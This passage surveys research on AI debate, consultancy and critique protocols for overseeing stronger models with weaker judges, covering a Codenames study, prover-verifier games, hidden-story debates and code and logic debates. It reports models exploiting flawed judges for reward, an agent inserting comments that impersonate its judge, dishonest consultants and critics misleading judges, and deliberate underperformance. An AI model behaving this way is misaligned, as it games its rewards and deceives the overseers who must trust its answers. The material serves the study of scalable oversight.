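An agent may leave a judge's flaw alone simply because it has not found it yet. To make the test harder, the researchers added an incentive to exploit the judge. The agent's reward rose with the flawed judge's score, J, and fell with the score a sound judge would have given, S. When the two agreed, the incentive changed nothing. A simple formula with these properties is

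reward = J + a × (J − S),

where a is the strength of the incentive. With a = 1, a clue that both judges score at 4 earns 4 points. A clue that deserves 2 but gets a 4 from the flawed judge earns 6, so the agent does better with the worse clue.

### Which protocol made up for which flaw

The agents were 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. They first learned the format of the game from random clues, so that they would not initially favour any particular judge. The table gives their results on 4,096 random boards, without the incentive and with it at a strength of 0.75 on the study's scale.

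| Protocol | Judge's flaw | True score | True score with incentive | Judge accuracy | Judge accuracy with incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 3.29 | 3.29 | 100% | 100% |
| Base | Lazy | 3.06 | 2.71 | 49% | 66% |
| Base | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 | 43% | 25% |
| Base | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 | 41% | 22% |
| Consultancy | None or lazy | 3.11 | 3.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 | 71% | 67% |
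| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 | 71% | 65% |
| Critiques | None, lazy or negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 | 91% | 91% |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 | 72% | 65% |

Judge accuracy is hard to compare across protocols because the judge gives a number in the base protocol and only accepts or rejects a list in the other two.

Consultancy fully made up for laziness, and critiques made up for both laziness and negligence. The researchers point out that this follows directly from the code, so the experiment measures how well an agent learns under a protocol that avoids the flaw.

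The consultancy agent reached 95% of the true score of an agent trained by a sound judge in the base protocol, and the critiques agent reached 90%. They also needed more computing. Both trained for 672 steps, compared with 336 in the base protocol, and each critiques step took about twice as much computing as a consultancy step because it trained two models. Reaching a score of 2.7 took about 50 steps in the base protocol, 200 in consultancy and 300 with critiques.

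Without the incentive, the protocols improved the agents very little. Consultancy raised the true score under a lazy judge from 3.06 to 3.11, and critiques raised it under a negligent judge from 2.78 to 2.95. With the incentive, critiques raised the score under a negligent judge from 1.73 to 2.87. The protocols therefore help most when the agent is looking for the judge's mistakes.

### How much incentive each protocol withstood

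In the base protocol, a small flaw in the judge and a moderate incentive were enough to lower the true score with little change in the judge's score. When the judge ignored only one bad word, an incentive of 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 but the judge's score by only about 0.05. In runs with the incentive and a flaw that the protocol did not cover, the true score rose at first and then fell.

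The researchers saw no effect in consultancy until the judge ignored two bad words. An incentive of 0.75 then lowered the true score by about 0.3. With critiques, the same incentive lowered the score by only 0.08 when the judge was negligent, but by 0.20 when it was biased. The comparison is rough because the protocols calculate rewards on different scales.

Consultancy's apparent resistance disappeared when the researchers replaced the language model with a search program. The program drew eight random clues and kept the one with the highest reward, including the incentive. Under a negligent judge, its true score was 1.12 in the base protocol and 1.09 in consultancy. With critiques, it scored 3.07 with or without the incentive. The language model may therefore have done better in consultancy only because it had learned to exploit the judge less thoroughly. The researchers suspect that the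 search could also exploit random quirks of the word embeddings, and that longer training might have produced more exploitation in consultancy and critiques.

### Faults the critic missed

With critiques, the judge was 91% accurate overall, but roughly two-thirds of the lists it accepted contained a mistake that the critic's three objections had missed. Agents in this protocol learned to list either all six good words or none, so the judge's average score of 0.78 accepted targets per board means it accepted a six-word list on about 13% of boards. A judge that correctly checked every word would have averaged 0.24, accepting a list on about 4% of boards. Overall accuracy was high mainly because most boards had either no list or one that the judge correctly rejected.

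The clues themselves were still fairly good, with a true score of 2.95, because a clue can work for three words even if the agent wrongly claims it works for six. But the agent's claims would often mislead an overseer who relied on them.

The extra computing reduced the judge's work from an average of 8.96 comparisons per clue in the base protocol to 4.52 in consultancy and 2.25 with critiques. The reduction from critiques should grow on larger boards, because the judge's work with critiques depends only on the number of objections.

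### Objections to the game

The judge's flaws suit the protocols unusually well, since the agent or the critic supplies exactly the kind of word the judge overlooks. The researchers argue that anyone who applies this kind of result to real work should explain how the protocol makes up for the judge's weakness and why the same mechanism would work there. They expect AI assistance to help people who fail to notice things, but not people whose final judgement is biased, and they call for research into how human judges are biased.

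A reader of the study commented that a critic in this game cannot raise a misleading objection, because the strongest objection names the bad word closest to the clue, and that word determines the true score. In a real debate, a critic might attack a correct answer with an objection that nobody can easily refute. The reader suggested adding neutral words, so that a critic could mislead a judge who has time to check only a few of them. One of the researchers replied that the biased judge might already cover this case, if it overestimated how close a bad word was to the clue. But the biased judge in the experiment only underestimated bad words, so it could not have rejected a good list for this reason.

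The reader also distinguished an agent that exploits a judge from one that deliberately underperforms. To study underperformance, the reader proposed rewarding the agent for getting the lowest true score it could while keeping the judge's score above a set level. An agent in consultancy might then exploit even a lazy judge, because the judge would not notice that the agent could have helped with more words.

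The fixed guessing program also limits the results. Agents in the base protocol learned clues that suited the program but looked strange to people. Stephenson and colleagues note that Codenames players built on word embeddings do badly with partners that work differently, so the true scores may not carry over to another guesser.

### Training the judge as well

An earlier line of experiments trains the judge along with the agent. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), a prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a particular answer, correct or not. The verifier learns to find the right answer, so it should rely on the prover's messages only as far as it can check them. For a simple problem, the study proves that ordinary training methods can find a reliable way for the two to communicate.

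*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) extended the idea to language models, using helpful provers that argue for correct solutions and "sneaky" provers that try to get wrong solutions accepted. The sneaky prover serves much the same purpose as the incentive in Codenames, but the verifier can learn from its tricks, whereas the Codenames judge stays the same. The method requires problems with known answers.

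A model that has to be both correct and easy to check may become less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) therefore divides the work between two models. A fixed solver chooses the answer, and a translator learns to keep that answer while rewriting the solution so that the verifier can check it.

### Debate training on a larger scale

Nobody appears to have repeated the Codenames study by December 2026, but a team at Google DeepMind trained much larger models in a similar way. Earlier work had trained debaters to argue about hidden stories, usually with the sides assigned. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, instead let the agent choose its own answer to competition-style mathematics problems:

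1. Alice writes a solution.
2. Bob writes a short critique of it.
3. A weaker, frozen judge decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It votes eight times, and Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour.
4. Bob gets the rest of the reward. One model plays both roles and learns from both.

The model was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her reward kept rising. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training she did this almost every time. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and Alice's peak without Bob.

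Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Without known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked or when to stop training.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words. Accuracy now held up better with a critique than without one, and better still when Alice could answer the critique. With her rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with a critique alone. The debates were less reassuring, since Bob often invented quotations and Alice responded with capital letters and accusations.

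In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. This test was easier than Codenames because Alice still earned more by giving answers the judge considered correct. The Codenames agent earned a bonus for fooling the judge, so further training strengthened the bad behaviour.

Mathematics also allowed the kind of misleading objection that Codenames ruled out. In early trials with no length limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting critiques to at most 150 words prevented this but also left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it. They describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions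 became more accurate even as the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

### Does the critic need training?

Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different conclusion in 2026 using a search similar to the one in the Codenames study. For each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics, it collected 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 critiques of each solution. It then selected solutions and critiques by how well they did with a weaker judge.

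Selecting the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy on the programming problems. Adding ordinary critiques removed this effect, and selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. Allowing a reply to the critique raised accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it in formal mathematics.

The search may have put too little pressure on the judge. It picked from a fixed set of solutions to each problem, whereas an agent in training can discover a trick on one problem and use it on all the others, as Alice did when she impersonated the judge. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and suggests that a stronger critic might matter only once the agent has learned to get around an ordinary critic.

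## Debates over texts the judge cannot read

In the pixel game, debaters who saw a whole picture showed the judge a few pixels of it. In later experiments, the debaters read a short story and argued about what happened in it, and the judge relied on their arguments and the passages they quoted.

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, many of them science fiction. Studies from 2023 onwards kept only hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but careful readers got right with unlimited time. Experimenters usually keep two of the four answers, the right one and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses would score about 50%.

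### Short arguments that did not help

The first experiments only partly hid the story from the judge. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

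The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. On the half of the questions with the most reliably tempting wrong answers, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The quotations helped, but the arguments didn't improve accuracy further. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they had stopped reading the arguments, or never started, because they didn't trust them.

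The two writers had worked independently, so neither had answered the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a written reply to each argument. The researchers also chose 16 judges who had done well in a trial, gave them up to five minutes per judgement and let them abstain. Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly when they saw only quotations and 72.2% when they also saw the arguments and replies. When the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

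### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge entirely and let the debate continue for as long as the judge wanted. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including quotations. The judge could ask questions and gave a probability for each candidate answer before deciding whether to continue.

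If the judge ended with probability p on the right answer after asking for t further rounds, the judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t.

This rewards judges for giving honest probabilities and discourages them from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story. For a judge who has put 80% on the right answer, another round is worthwhile only if it raises that figure to about 83%.

The researchers collected 413 sessions. In debates between people, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancies with a human consultant. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Consultants could write and quote twice as much per turn as each debater, so the limits on text per round were the same under both protocols.

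Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive evidence, which an opponent could have quoted in a debate. The most common problem in misjudged debates was that the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence that a better debater might have found.

The advantage of debate disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at lying. When it was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% if it argued for the right one. Consultancy therefore looked safer with GPT-4 partly because GPT-4 was a poor consultant.

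The ten-point lead in the human sessions is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison was also imperfect, because the researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of debaters changed over that time.

### Language models learn to argue

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) got better results from language models by selecting for persuasiveness. Before each turn, the strongest debater wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. This selection did not use the right answers. Debates lasted three rounds, with a total limit of 900 words. Software compared every quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified, and the researchers told judges to trust only those.

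Language models acting as judges were 76% accurate in debates, 54% in consultancies and 48% without help. Human judges were 88%, 78% and 60% accurate, respectively. In Quanta Magazine, Michael attributed the results to models finally becoming good enough at debating.

Khan and colleagues also held a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of selection, and gave each one an Elo rating for persuasiveness. Judges were more accurate when debaters had higher ratings, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. Selection improved arguments on both sides, but it helped the honest side more in debates and the dishonest side more in consultancies.

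Khan and colleagues suggest that the consultants were poor liars at first because their developers had trained them to be helpful and honest. They were already good at defending right answers, so they had more to gain from practice at defending wrong ones. The debaters had the same weakness and often conceded when assigned a wrong answer, although the researchers adjusted the debaters' instructions to reduce this. The results may therefore not apply to a model that is willing and able to deceive.

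### Why the later debates succeeded

The studies differ both in their debates and in what they compared debate with. The first row below covers only the half of the questions described earlier, and the second uses the milder penalty for wrong answers.

| Experiment | Judge's access to the story | Compared with | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | Quotations without arguments | 73.3% | 71.7% |
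| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Up to 5 minutes | Quotations without arguments | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | None | Consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | None | Consultancy | 54% | 76% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | None | Consultancy | 78% | 88% |

Michael and colleagues attribute their better result to longer debates, questions from the judge and a fully hidden story. A debater who may face another round has more reason to avoid a lie that the opponent can expose. A judge who can skim the story needs the debaters less.

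Later experiments give little support to the first two explanations. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and weaker ones got worse as the debate went on. Longer exchanges may still matter for people. In a quarter of the misjudged human debates, the judge had stopped after the first round, before either debater could reply to the other.

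The evidence for verified quotations is stronger. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, model judges became less accurate, because a dishonest debater could make up a different story. Judges who saw only the quotations were much more accurate than those who saw both quotations and arguments. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find a debate more natural to read with them.

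This fits the null results of 2022, in which quotations also helped and arguments did not. In those experiments the comparison group also saw the quotations, so the experiments tested only the value of the arguments. The later experiments counted the quotations as part of debate, which partly explains the change from no effect to a large gain.

Human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters combined, so quotations alone do not explain why debate beat consultancy. In a debate, an honest opponent also chooses quotations, and has good reason to include the passage that settles the question, which a dishonest consultant could leave out.

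### Training debaters on hidden stories

Unlike choosing the best of 16 arguments, training changes the model that writes them and gives it more opportunity to learn tricks that work on a particular judge.

In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained a debater and a judge at the same time, both based on Claude 2. The debater wrote one argument for each answer without seeing the opposing one, and Radhakrishnan rewarded it according to how strongly the judge preferred that argument. The judge learned from the right answers to 1,586 questions, and Radhakrishnan tested it on 500 others.

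Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that received the same training but saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67%, so the trained judge had learned to make better use of the arguments. The debater also became more persuasive, but Radhakrishnan found no strong link between its persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy, which suggests that most of the gain came from training the judge. Because a model could reach about 67% without knowing anything about the story, the debates had less room to improve accuracy.

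In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated the two effects by freezing the judge. They first trained GPT-4-Turbo on verdicts from earlier human judges. This made its probabilities more accurate and reduced its tendency to agree with whoever was speaking. They then trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to win debates:

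1. The model debated a copy of itself about a story.
2. At each turn, it wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each one.
3. Training made the model more likely to write the version that left the judge more confident in its answer.

On 433 new questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the model before this stage of training. The judge was the same in both cases, and the training did not use the correct answers. The result therefore supports the idea behind debate more directly than Radhakrishnan's does, although the gain is small.

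A consultant trained in the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge did not become more accurate. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. When GPT-4o replaced the original judge, it ranked the versions of the debater almost exactly as the original judge had (a correlation of 0.98), but it agreed much less about the consultants (0.51). Some of what the consultant had learned probably worked only on the judge it had trained against.

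### The trouble with assigned answers

Most of these results compare debate with a consultant that must defend the wrong answer half the time, which limits the judge's accuracy under consultancy if it tends to trust the consultant. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer in 90% of sessions. Even if it accepts every right answer, it must accept 80% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy cannot exceed 60%. Arnesen and colleagues report that the judge in Khan and colleagues' study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

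Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that a win over this baseline shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing the wrong side alone half the time. Arnesen and colleagues measured how much of debate's advantage comes from this difference:

| What the judge considers | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, assigned either answer | 68% |
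| One consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants' speeches together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first row and the last come from hearing both sides. At most two come from letting the debaters respond to each other, and even those may reflect differences in training, since the consultants had never practised against an opponent. Rebuttal is central to the theory of debate, but it helped the judge little here. Debates with one turn, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as debates with two.

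Random assignment also hides a danger that real overseers would face. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that people are tempted to defer to a system they know is usually right. When the consultant is wrong half the time, judges have good reason to stay suspicious. In one of the paper's experiments, 192 people answered specialist questions with help from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand made people more accurate when GPT-4 was wrong, but not overall.

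*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argues that debate should instead have to beat open consultancy, in which an expert chooses which answer to defend and is trained to be as convincing as possible. If true answers are usually easier to defend, the expert will learn to choose them, even if it would rather deceive the judge.

Roger describes a case where open consultancy beats debate. Suppose the judge gives arguments for the right answer 60 points on average and arguments for the wrong one 55, but individual scores vary unpredictably with a standard deviation of 50. If debate only puts the two arguments side by side, the right one scores higher about 53% of the time. An open consultant that knows the averages picks the right answer every time. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat debate on QuALITY if researchers trained the expert for it.

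Readers of the proposal raised several objections. One reader, who had worked on the original consultancy experiments, defended random assignment because it puts both protocols on an equal footing and gives the judge nothing to gain from blind trust. This reader thought open consultancy should be compared with open debate, in which the debaters' chances of winning also influence which answer they choose.

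Another reader rejected the assumption that an argument is equally convincing under every protocol. A novice might accept both a proof that the square root of 3 is irrational and a false proof that it is rational if shown them on different days. Seeing the two together forces the novice to compare them. If lies are more convincing than the truth when judged alone, an open consultant, which chooses its side, will always lie, while one assigned a side will lie only half the time.

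Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues avoid having to assume how often the expert lies. They measure the difference between the reward for arguing honestly and the reward for arguing dishonestly:

score difference = log(p₁) − log(p₂).

Here p₁ is the probability that the judge gives the right answer when the agent argues for it, and p₂ is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer when the agent argues for that one. If these are 80% and 60%, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. A positive value means the agent does better by arguing for the right answer, whichever answer it currently prefers to argue for.

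The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, and some agents had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate rewarded honesty more than any other protocol tested, and the number of turns made no significant difference. Consultancy did worse than rewarding the agent for agreeing with what the judge already believed. These results support debate, but they also confirm that consultancy is a weak baseline.

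### Fact checks in invented worlds

Another problem with using QuALITY in experiments with model judges is that its stories are public, so a judge may have been trained on them. A 2026 experiment avoided this by having Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One question asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy compared with its rival's.

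Two copies of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, read the description and debated each question for three rounds. The judge was either a third copy of the same model or an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge could not read the description, but it could submit a limited number of statements from the debate to a fact checker. The checker was another copy of the larger model, which had the description and was supposed to reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

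The table shows how often the dishonest debater won. The figures for up to five checks come from 318 debates, three for each question, and the figure for 20 checks comes from 39 debates.

| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

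Both judges did worse with a few checks than with none. The experimenter read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but wrongly with them, and found two main causes.

In about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes, the judge asked about a statement by the honest debater that was true or nearly true, and the checker called it false. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of iron "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, so the checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", which made the honest debater appear to be lying.

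The smaller judge usually went wrong in a different way. In about 80% of its new mistakes, it asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The checker correctly confirmed the statement, and the judge took this as support for the debater's whole case.

The experimenter thinks the judges misread fact checks mainly because of how the checker was designed. The judges also trusted a debater because of a true remark that proved nothing, and the experimenter thinks this may happen less as judges become more capable, since the larger model already did it less often. But people make both mistakes too, so a better checker and a stronger judge might not remove either problem.

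The effect is clearest for the larger judge, whose errors rose from about 6 debates to 30. The starting figure may be low in large part because the dishonest debater lied poorly. In the one debate that the experimenter published in part, it accepted the main facts and disputed their importance, although it could have invented other facts. The experimenter also suspects that the model was too weak to build convincing arguments with subtle errors. A better liar might win more often without checks, which would make checks more valuable.

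The results are compatible with the benefit of verified quotations. Software can verify a quotation by looking for an exact match, whereas the checker had to decide what the text implied and could misinterpret it. Debaters in the story experiments also introduced quotations during the debate, so the opponent could explain why one was irrelevant. In the invented worlds, the judge made its checks after the debate, when nobody could correct a misleading result.

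### What a hidden text can stand in for

A hidden story is a reasonable model of a dispute about company records or a large scientific literature, where the judge would also depend on experts to find the relevant passages. Human debaters could settle most questions by revealing 3.5% of a story, which is encouraging. But a real body of evidence could be thousands of times longer, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether the method would work at that scale.

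The analogy is weaker for knowledge that nobody can quote. Michael and colleagues mention expert intuition and patterns learned from very many examples. A language model may have such knowledge without being able to cite a passage that proves it. The judges in Michael and colleagues' study also began with no opinion about the story, whereas a judge of a political or ethical question may start with a strong one.

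Debate can also easily beat a judge working alone when the text is hidden, because any protocol that passes on part of the story gives the judge information, even if the arguments are useless. To test whether the arguments help, researchers need to compare debate with the same evidence presented without arguments, as Parrish and colleagues did in 2022.

This advantage disappears when the gap is one of ability, because the judge already has all the evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes that results in that setting are mixed.

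## Debates over code, logic and science

A judge can read every line of a computer program and still miss the bug. When debaters have more ability than the judge but no extra information, they can help only by improving the judge's reasoning. Results in these debates have been weaker and less consistent than in debates about stories hidden from the judge.

### Nine tasks and four judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on 128 questions from each of nine collections, reducing every question to a choice between one right and one wrong answer. For three collections, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. For another five, which covered school mathematics, logic puzzles, graduate-level science, college subjects and popular misconceptions, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The last had questions about pictures that everyone could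 see. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

Debate beat standard consultancy on every type of task. A harder test was whether it also beat a judge who answered the question alone. When the article was hidden, it did so for every judge except the weakest. On the five text collections with nothing hidden, the result depended on the judge:

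| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging arguments from copies of itself and so had no stronger model to learn from. The two judges between these two in strength are the most relevant to oversight, and debate helped them slightly or not at all.

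Changes to the format made little difference. Judges did about as well after one round as after three, and choosing the most persuasive of four arguments did not help them. Letting a judge reason step by step before its verdict either had no effect or made it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning gives less weight to the debaters' better reasoning.

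They also suggest that the comparison may be unfair to debate, because developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge arguments. Training judges on debates would test this explanation, and it helped in some of the hidden-story experiments.

### When the agent picks its own answer

Kenton and colleagues studied open consultancy by selecting the sessions in which the strong model happened to defend the answer it would have given anyway. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it chose and its opponent must defend the other.

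The strong model chose the right answer on 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. In open consultancy, judges accepted the consultant's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected far more of the wrong answers, but also a few more of the right ones.

Overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose, for example, that an agent answers 100 questions and gets 84 right. In open consultancy, the judge accepts 90% of right and wrong answers alike. In open debate, the judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

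| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 75.6 | 67.2 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14.4 | 6.4 |
| Judge accuracy | 77.2% | 76.8% |

Open debate and open consultancy have almost the same accuracy, but training with open consultancy would reward more than twice as many wrong answers. Training with open debate would withhold reward from more right answers. Which mistake is worse depends on the task, but rewarding wrong answers more directly teaches an agent to mislead its judge.

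### Adding a critic to code and logic problems

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did not meaningfully improve a judge's verdicts on programming and reasoning problems. Their judges were small models, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, overseeing somewhat larger ones. Later that year Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, got a positive result with more capable models and harder problems. Their protocol has four steps:

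1. The agent writes a solution.
2. A critic, which is a copy of the same model, reads the solution and explains why it agrees or disagrees.
3. The agent and the critic exchange further speeches.
4. A weaker judge, who can see the problem and the whole exchange, decides whether the solution is correct.

No model has to defend an answer that conflicts with its own. The main baseline is open consultancy, which has no critic. A second baseline, in which the judge sees only the problem and the solution, is closest to ordinary training with an AI judge.

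The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. In June the researchers added competition mathematics in a rewritten forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

They measured the judge's verdicts with macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of such solutions that the judge identifies. The score for one verdict is

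F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. It penalises a judge who favours one verdict. If 61% of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

| Problems | Agent and critic | Judge | Solution alone | Open consultancy | Solution and first critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
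| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
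| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of these eight cases as successes because debate clearly beat open consultancy in them. Only four are successes if debate is instead compared with showing the judge the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 on mathematics with a full debate and 0.750 with no debate. Consultancy lowered the scores of all three mathematics judges, since hearing an agent defend its solution made them more likely to accept a wrong one. Debate's lead over consultancy in mathematics therefore comes partly from reversing the drop in scores that the consultant caused.

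Debate outperformed both baselines on logic puzzles, and on code with the larger Qwen pair. In these three cases, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, while the share of correct solutions that the judge rejected stayed about the same.

The size of the gain on code is less certain. The judge's original instructions were to be sceptical, which made it reject many correct solutions in consultancy. With simpler instructions, debate's lead over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

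Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful code and logic cases, judges who saw only that message agreed with judges who saw the full debate on 94–99% of verdicts. Rebuttals also added little in the hidden-story experiments. This result concerns only the verdicts, so it does not show whether rebuttals would help in training.

### When a critic is useful

Elasky and colleagues expected the critic to help because models are usually better at checking answers than at producing them. This was true in every pairing of their original code and logic study, where models that solved 60–74% of the problems judged 76–91% of the solutions correctly. But debate failed in two of the five pairings, so the models' advantage at checking could not explain when debate worked.

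Debate helped when the critic classified solutions better than the judge did when the judge saw the solution alone. In the two failures, the critic had little or no advantage, scoring slightly below the judge for gpt-oss and 0.7 points above it for the smaller Qwen pair. An agent's advantage at solving problems poorly predicted whether debate would help. The larger Qwen agent solved 8.5 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, and the gpt-oss agent solved 8.7 points more than its own, but debate helped only the Qwen judge.

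The judge also has to check the critic's claims. The first version of the post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gives one example where this worked and one where it didn't.

In the successful case, the task was to build a rooted tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number s. The agent's program rejected a request as impossible only if s was less than n. The smallest possible total is actually 2n − 1, reached when every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one. The program therefore failed to reject n = 3 and s = 3, for example, although the total must be at least 5. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a case that broke the program, and the judge confirmed it.

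In the case that failed, a critic correctly said that another program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge's table of checks listed a special case for n = 0 that did not exist in the code, and the judge rejected the criticism with high confidence. The judge had the evidence and could have verified it in a few seconds.

Elasky and colleagues reviewed the judges' written reasoning to measure how often they actually checked a solution. Judges in the successful pairings checked in 78–100% of the verdicts reviewed. Judges in the other pairings checked less often when a critic was present. For the gpt-oss judge, the rate fell from 67–82% in the two formats without a critic to 16–31% in the two with one.

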